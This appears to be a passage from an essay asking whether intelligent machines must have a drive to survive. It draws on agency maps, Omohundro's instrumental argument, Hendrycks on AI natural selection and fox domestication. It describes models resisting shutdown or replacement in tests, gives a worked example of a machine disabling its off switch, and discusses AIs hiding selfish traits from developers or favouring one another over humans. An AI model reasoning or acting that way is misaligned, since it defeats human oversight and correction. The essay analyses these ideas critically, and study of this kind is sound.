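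The comparison may not hold for software. Tasks that share a network can interfere, but Goldfeder and colleagues note that some large models avoid part of this interference by sending each query to a specialised part of the network. A system that passes chess positions to a chess program and proteins to a protein program also has both capabilities. It still has to recognise which program a problem needs and combine the answers sensibly, which may be difficult when a problem doesn't fit any of the programs. The proofs of 2026 don't establish how difficult that will be.

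Kelly is surely right that no ability can increase forever, but the limits differ greatly between tasks. An ordinary adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly. Sorting also has a fixed limit. Eight cards can be in 40,320 orders, and comparing two cards can at best halve the number of possible orders remaining, so no mind can be sure of sorting them in fewer than 16 comparisons. A careful person with the right method can reach that limit. In mathematics, people were evidently below the limit, but nobody knows how far below. The physical limits on energy and signal speed are much too distant to settle the question.

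More intelligence may also achieve less than expected where progress depends on experiments. Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone is enough "thinkism". Cells take days or years to show the effects of a treatment, however intelligent the experimenter is, and he argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He probably overstates this, since a better mind could find more in old data and choose its experiments more carefully, but it would still have to wait for their results.

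## Every intelligent animal looks after itself. Must an intelligent machine?

Solé and colleagues drew a second map for minds with neurons, and added robots and computer programs to it. Its three axes are computational complexity, the complexity of interactions between individuals, and agency, which is roughly how far a system acts to keep itself going. Ant colonies rank high on interaction although each ant is simple. Honeybees rank higher on agency because each bee learns and remembers, and people rank higher still. Machines cluster where computation is high and agency is low, and a wide gap separates them from intelligent animals.

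Every highly intelligent animal finds food and avoids danger, and nobody has found one that is indifferent to its own survival. One could infer that builders can't separate intelligence from the drive to survive either. If so, a machine would either have that drive or never become very intelligent. This inference has the same two steps as before, although here nature lacks a combination of traits rather than a single capability.

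### What the map measures

Solé and colleagues define agency in terms of survival. An organism that stops acting soon dies, whereas people can copy, pause, reset and restart a program without any loss to it, and they also choose its goals. The formal definition starts from viability, V, which measures how far a system is from death or breakdown. The system's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions. J(π) is the total viability it can expect over some period if it follows that rule. Then:

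agency = |∂J / ∂π|

Agency is therefore how much a system's prospects change when its way of choosing actions changes. As a simplified example, suppose viability is 1 while a system is alive or running and 0 afterwards, added up over ten days. A mouse that searches for food lasts all ten days, while one that stays in its nest lasts four, so the choice makes a difference of six. A chess program runs for all ten days whether it plays well or badly, so its choices make no difference to its total.

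Now suppose the program's owner starts deleting programs that lose, and a bad player lasts only four days. The program's choices then matter as much to its existence as the mouse's choices do to the mouse's, although nothing inside the program has changed. The formula measures what is at stake for a system, not whether the system cares. Part of the gap on the map therefore reflects how people treat their machines.

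Machines can also have a little agency with hardly any intelligence. Solé and colleagues mention the homeostat, which the psychiatrist Ross Ashby built in the 1940s. Whenever its readings left a permitted range, it rearranged its connections at random until it became stable again.

Solé and colleagues attribute the gaps among systems without neurons mostly to untried designs, but in their general discussion they describe the gaps in all their maps as signs of deep constraints and trade-offs. The gaps in Raup's map of shells could also be read either way. Both explanations probably apply to the agency gap. Engineers seldom want a program whose existence depends on its own efforts, and they cannot yet build anything that replaces its own parts as thoroughly as an organism does.

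A third map ranks partnerships between people and AI by the complexity of the AI, the control that people keep, and the richness of the exchange between the two. The region with complex AI and rich conversation was largely empty in 2015. Language models filled it within ten years, so its emptiness did not indicate a barrier.

### Where the drive to survive comes from

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence provides the means to reach a goal but not the goal. They compared it to horns, which help an animal fight but do not make it want to. Natural intelligence evolved because it helped animals survive and reproduce, so it always comes with instincts that serve those ends. AI never went through natural selection, so they expected it to serve whatever goals people give it.

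A brilliant animal that did not eat would leave no descendants, so we would expect never to find one even if such a mind were possible. If we start with a 0.3 probability that some barrier prevents such minds, and a 0.99 probability of finding none in nature without a barrier, then finding none raises the probability of a barrier only to 0.302. A mind that does not object to being switched off is a case of value discordance, meaning that people may want it but selection did not favor it.

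Zador and LeCun also discuss dominance, which is separate from survival. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males often fight over mates. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either. Zador and LeCun infer that the wish to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Their examples suggest that a highly intelligent animal need not want to dominate others. But a female elephant still runs from danger, so the examples do not show that intelligence can exist without self-preservation.

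A machine might also protect itself for a reason that has nothing to do with evolution. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich cite AI researcher Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Suppose a machine's only goal is to finish a month-long survey of a bridge. It has a 90% chance of finishing if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that its owners will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is therefore 72%, which rises to 90% if it disables the switch. A machine that compares only these two numbers will disable the switch, even though it has no fear of death.

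The reason disappears if the machine's goal includes leaving the switch alone, or if the machine does not plan far enough ahead to consider the switch. So the argument does not prove that every intelligent machine must protect itself, only that self-protection can appear without anyone intending it. Engineers cannot yet reliably give a network exactly the goals they intend.

### What trained models have done

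Since 2025, several groups have reported that some language models act to avoid shutdown or replacement in artificial tests. Geoffrey Hinton concluded from one report that models "want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) is sceptical of this conclusion, because the researchers had told the model to put one goal above everything else and made clear that a shutdown would defeat it. When the magazine asked Hinton about this, he gave a version of Omohundro's argument, that an intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will see that it needs to survive.

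Another possible explanation is imitation. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who want to live and fictional machines that refuse to be switched off. A model could acquire from this writing the drives that people evolved through natural selection.

On either explanation, Zador and LeCun were too confident that a machine would not protect itself unless somebody designed it to. But the behaviour does not look much like an animal's instinct, which operates all the time. The same kinds of model finish huge numbers of ordinary conversations without trying to prolong them. The tests are better evidence that self-protection can arise under some conditions than that it always accompanies intelligence.

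### Can a mind think without needing anything?

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, defend the link between intelligence and drives from the opposite direction. They argue that a system with no needs of its own cannot be generally intelligent:

1. An organism continually rebuilds and repairs the parts that keep it alive. Because it can fail, some things are good or bad for it, and this gives it goals.
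2. Having goals allows it to notice what the things around it could be used for, including uses that nobody has thought of before.
3. General intelligence requires this kind of improvisation.
4. A program does not maintain itself, so it has no goals and cannot improvise.

They illustrate the second point with an engine block. Someone could use it as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts. No list of its uses would be complete, and none of these uses follows logically from another. They argue that a program can only work out what was already implicit in the categories its programmers gave it, and conclude that general AI cannot run on an ordinary computer.

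If Roli and colleagues are right, the absence of intelligence without drives in nature reflects a design barrier, at least for computer programs. But their claim about categories fits older planning programs much better than neural networks, which form many of their own categories from examples. Roli's group also applied the argument to mathematics, holding that a mathematician's insight is not algorithmic. Whether or not they had any insights, AI systems with no bodies to maintain have since helped to settle problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

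Roli and colleagues also write that a program's actions never come from the history of its own internal organisation. A commenter in the online discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replied that a language model has gigabytes of such history in its trained weights. The reply seems right about history, but it doesn't answer the claim about goals, because the weights are a kind of memory and having a memory doesn't mean having needs.

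Jaeger has continued to defend the distinction. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) argues that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and will not become them. In *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (Brain Inspired, July 2026), he discussed a narrower difference, the ability to judge which problems are relevant. This version is easier to defend, because the models of 2026 were much better at solving problems people posed than at open-ended research. But a lack of quick feedback could explain that weakness just as well as a lack of needs.

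Even if Jaeger is right that programs cannot want anything, his view does little to support the argument from absence. The programs that prove theorems would then be highly capable without having any drives, a combination that nature lacks.

### Would competition make machines selfish?

Zador and LeCun's reassurance depends on AI not being subject to natural selection. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that it will be. According to Lewontin, selection requires only that individuals vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread more than others, so it can happen without genes or living cells. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers produce many versions, build new ones from old ones, and keep those that succeed.

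Hendrycks expects this process to favour traits that nobody wants. A system embedded in a company's daily work is more likely to remain in use than one that is easy to switch off. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so it may earn more and attract more imitators. Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it.

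Developers could try to select against such behaviour, but Hendrycks doubts this would be enough. Systems that understand their situation may hide the behaviour, rival companies may build less scrupulous systems, and people may come to depend on a system before discovering the problem.

The outcome depends on the balance between the two kinds of selection. Suppose that 1% of AI systems have a selfish trait that makes them spread 5% faster than others in each generation. Selfish systems would make up half of all systems after about 94 generations. If developers found and removed 10% of the selfish systems in every generation, the trait would die out instead. If they removed only 4%, it would still reach half, but after about 580 generations. Hendrycks's conditions guarantee some kind of selection, but they do not determine whether it favors selfish systems.

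### Workers that never breed

Sterile insects are the best natural test of whether selection always produces individuals that put themselves first. Many worker ants, bees and wasps spend their lives gathering food, tending larvae and guarding a queen, and never have young of their own. A honeybee may die when it stings an intruder. Hendrycks notes that Darwin found this arrangement very puzzling.

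Biologists explain this kind of helping by kin selection. Suppose an animal that helps its mother has two fewer young of its own, but its mother raises five more. On average, the animal shares half its genes with each of its young and with each full sibling. A gene for helping therefore loses two chances to be passed on and gains five, so it spreads even though the helper has fewer young.

Selection can therefore produce competent individuals that will die for something other than themselves. However, a worker still feeds itself and usually avoids danger, and the colony as a whole looks after itself well. Individual insects are also far less intelligent than crows or apes, so they are not the missing example of an intelligent animal that doesn't look after itself. People come closer in one respect, because some choose celibacy, go on hunger strike or die for a cause. High intelligence can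 evidently serve goals that override survival, even in an animal with a strong drive to survive.

The insects may be a better guide to AI than solitary animals are, because a company can run thousands of identical copies of a model, and almost everything in one copy survives in the others if that copy is ended. Even strong selection might therefore produce copies that are indifferent to their own end, provided the model itself stays in use. Hendrycks similarly says that selfishness in his sense does not always imply self-preservation, since an agent may sacrifice itself for others that carry the same information.

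A worker bee's sacrifice is not very reassuring for people, because it benefits the bee's relatives, and a model's relatives are other models. Hendrycks expects kin selection among AIs to make them favour one another over humans.

### Breeding for tameness

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but reply that dog breeding does too. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and often kill aggressive ones or prevent them from breeding. Such selection favours whatever the breeder wants. Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild.

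The best-known domestication experiment began in the Soviet Union in 1959. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev took 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms and bred those that reacted least fearfully when someone put a hand into the cage. According to *Human Social Evolution*, about 10% of each generation, the tamest, became parents. By the sixth generation, some foxes were seeking out human company as dogs do. Belyaev's colleague Lyudmila Trut wrote in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* (Scientific American, 2017) that these "elite" foxes made up 2% of the sixth generation and about 70% of the foxes at the time of writing.

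*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces Belyaev's foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late 1800s and the animals were already unusually friendly. His selection therefore probably worked on differences that already existed, though people often describe the experiment as turning wild animals into pets in ten generations. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, a genetic study of the foxes, reaches the same conclusion from how quickly they changed. When Belyaev tried river otters from the wild, few bred in captivity, and he gave up.

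Lord and colleagues also doubt that selection for tameness produced the floppy ears, curled tails and white patches the foxes became famous for. Curled tails occurred in 9% of selected foxes and 1% of unselected ones, and white patches in 12% and 1%. Ears that were slow to stand up were rare in both groups, at 0.23% and 0.17%. Some of these traits had already appeared in Canada, and in such small populations chance alone could have made them more common. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply, accepts the point about the foxes' origins but considers the critics' criteria for a domestication trait too strict. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* offers a different explanation, stated in its title.

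The change in behaviour is not disputed, and Lord and colleagues accept that the difference between the selected foxes and the others is inherited. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes a comparison of up to 19 foxes from a line bred for tameness for more than 30 generations with about 10 ordinary farm foxes. The tame foxes had lower levels of a stress hormone and were more willing to eat when a person was present. Crosses between the two groups fell in between.

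The experiment is good evidence that selection can remove fear of people and aggression towards them without removing intelligence. Kukekova (2012) reports that the tame foxes became better at communicating with people, although nobody had selected them for that. But a tame fox still eats, mates and looks after itself. Belyaev never tried to breed a fox that did not care whether it lived, and such an animal would have been hard to keep alive long enough to breed.

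Engineers do not have this difficulty, because a program does not need to look after itself to be copied. They can also copy a single tested system exactly, whereas about 30% of the foxes still fell short of the top grade after nearly sixty years of breeding. Exact copying also repeats any undiscovered faults in every copy. A breeder who judges foxes by their behaviour can be fairly sure that they are not pretending to be tame, but a machine that understands the test might pretend.

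### When the breeder loses control

Boudry and Friederich reply that such deception cannot explain how selection made a machine selfish, because the machine would need to be somewhat selfish already to hide its selfishness. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks's evolutionary argument but not to Omohundro's, because a machine could have a reason to protect itself even if it had never been selected for selfishness. Boudry and Friederich leave Omohundro's argument outside the scope of their paper.

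They also stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. But market competition is not always harmful. Airlines compete partly on safety, and flying has become much safer, helped by regulation and better engineering. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and is so hard to understand, but they point out that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics, though they occasionally produced a poisonous variety of potato.

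Boudry and Friederich disagree with Hendrycks less than it first appears, because they share his view of what would happen if people lost control of which systems are copied. Domesticated animals that escape and choose their own mates become feral, and blind selection acts on them again. Similarly, Boudry and Friederich think that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power could become selfish in the way Hendrycks fears. They add that very intelligent systems might plan their own development and leave little to blind selection. In that case, too, people would no longer choose which traits to keep.
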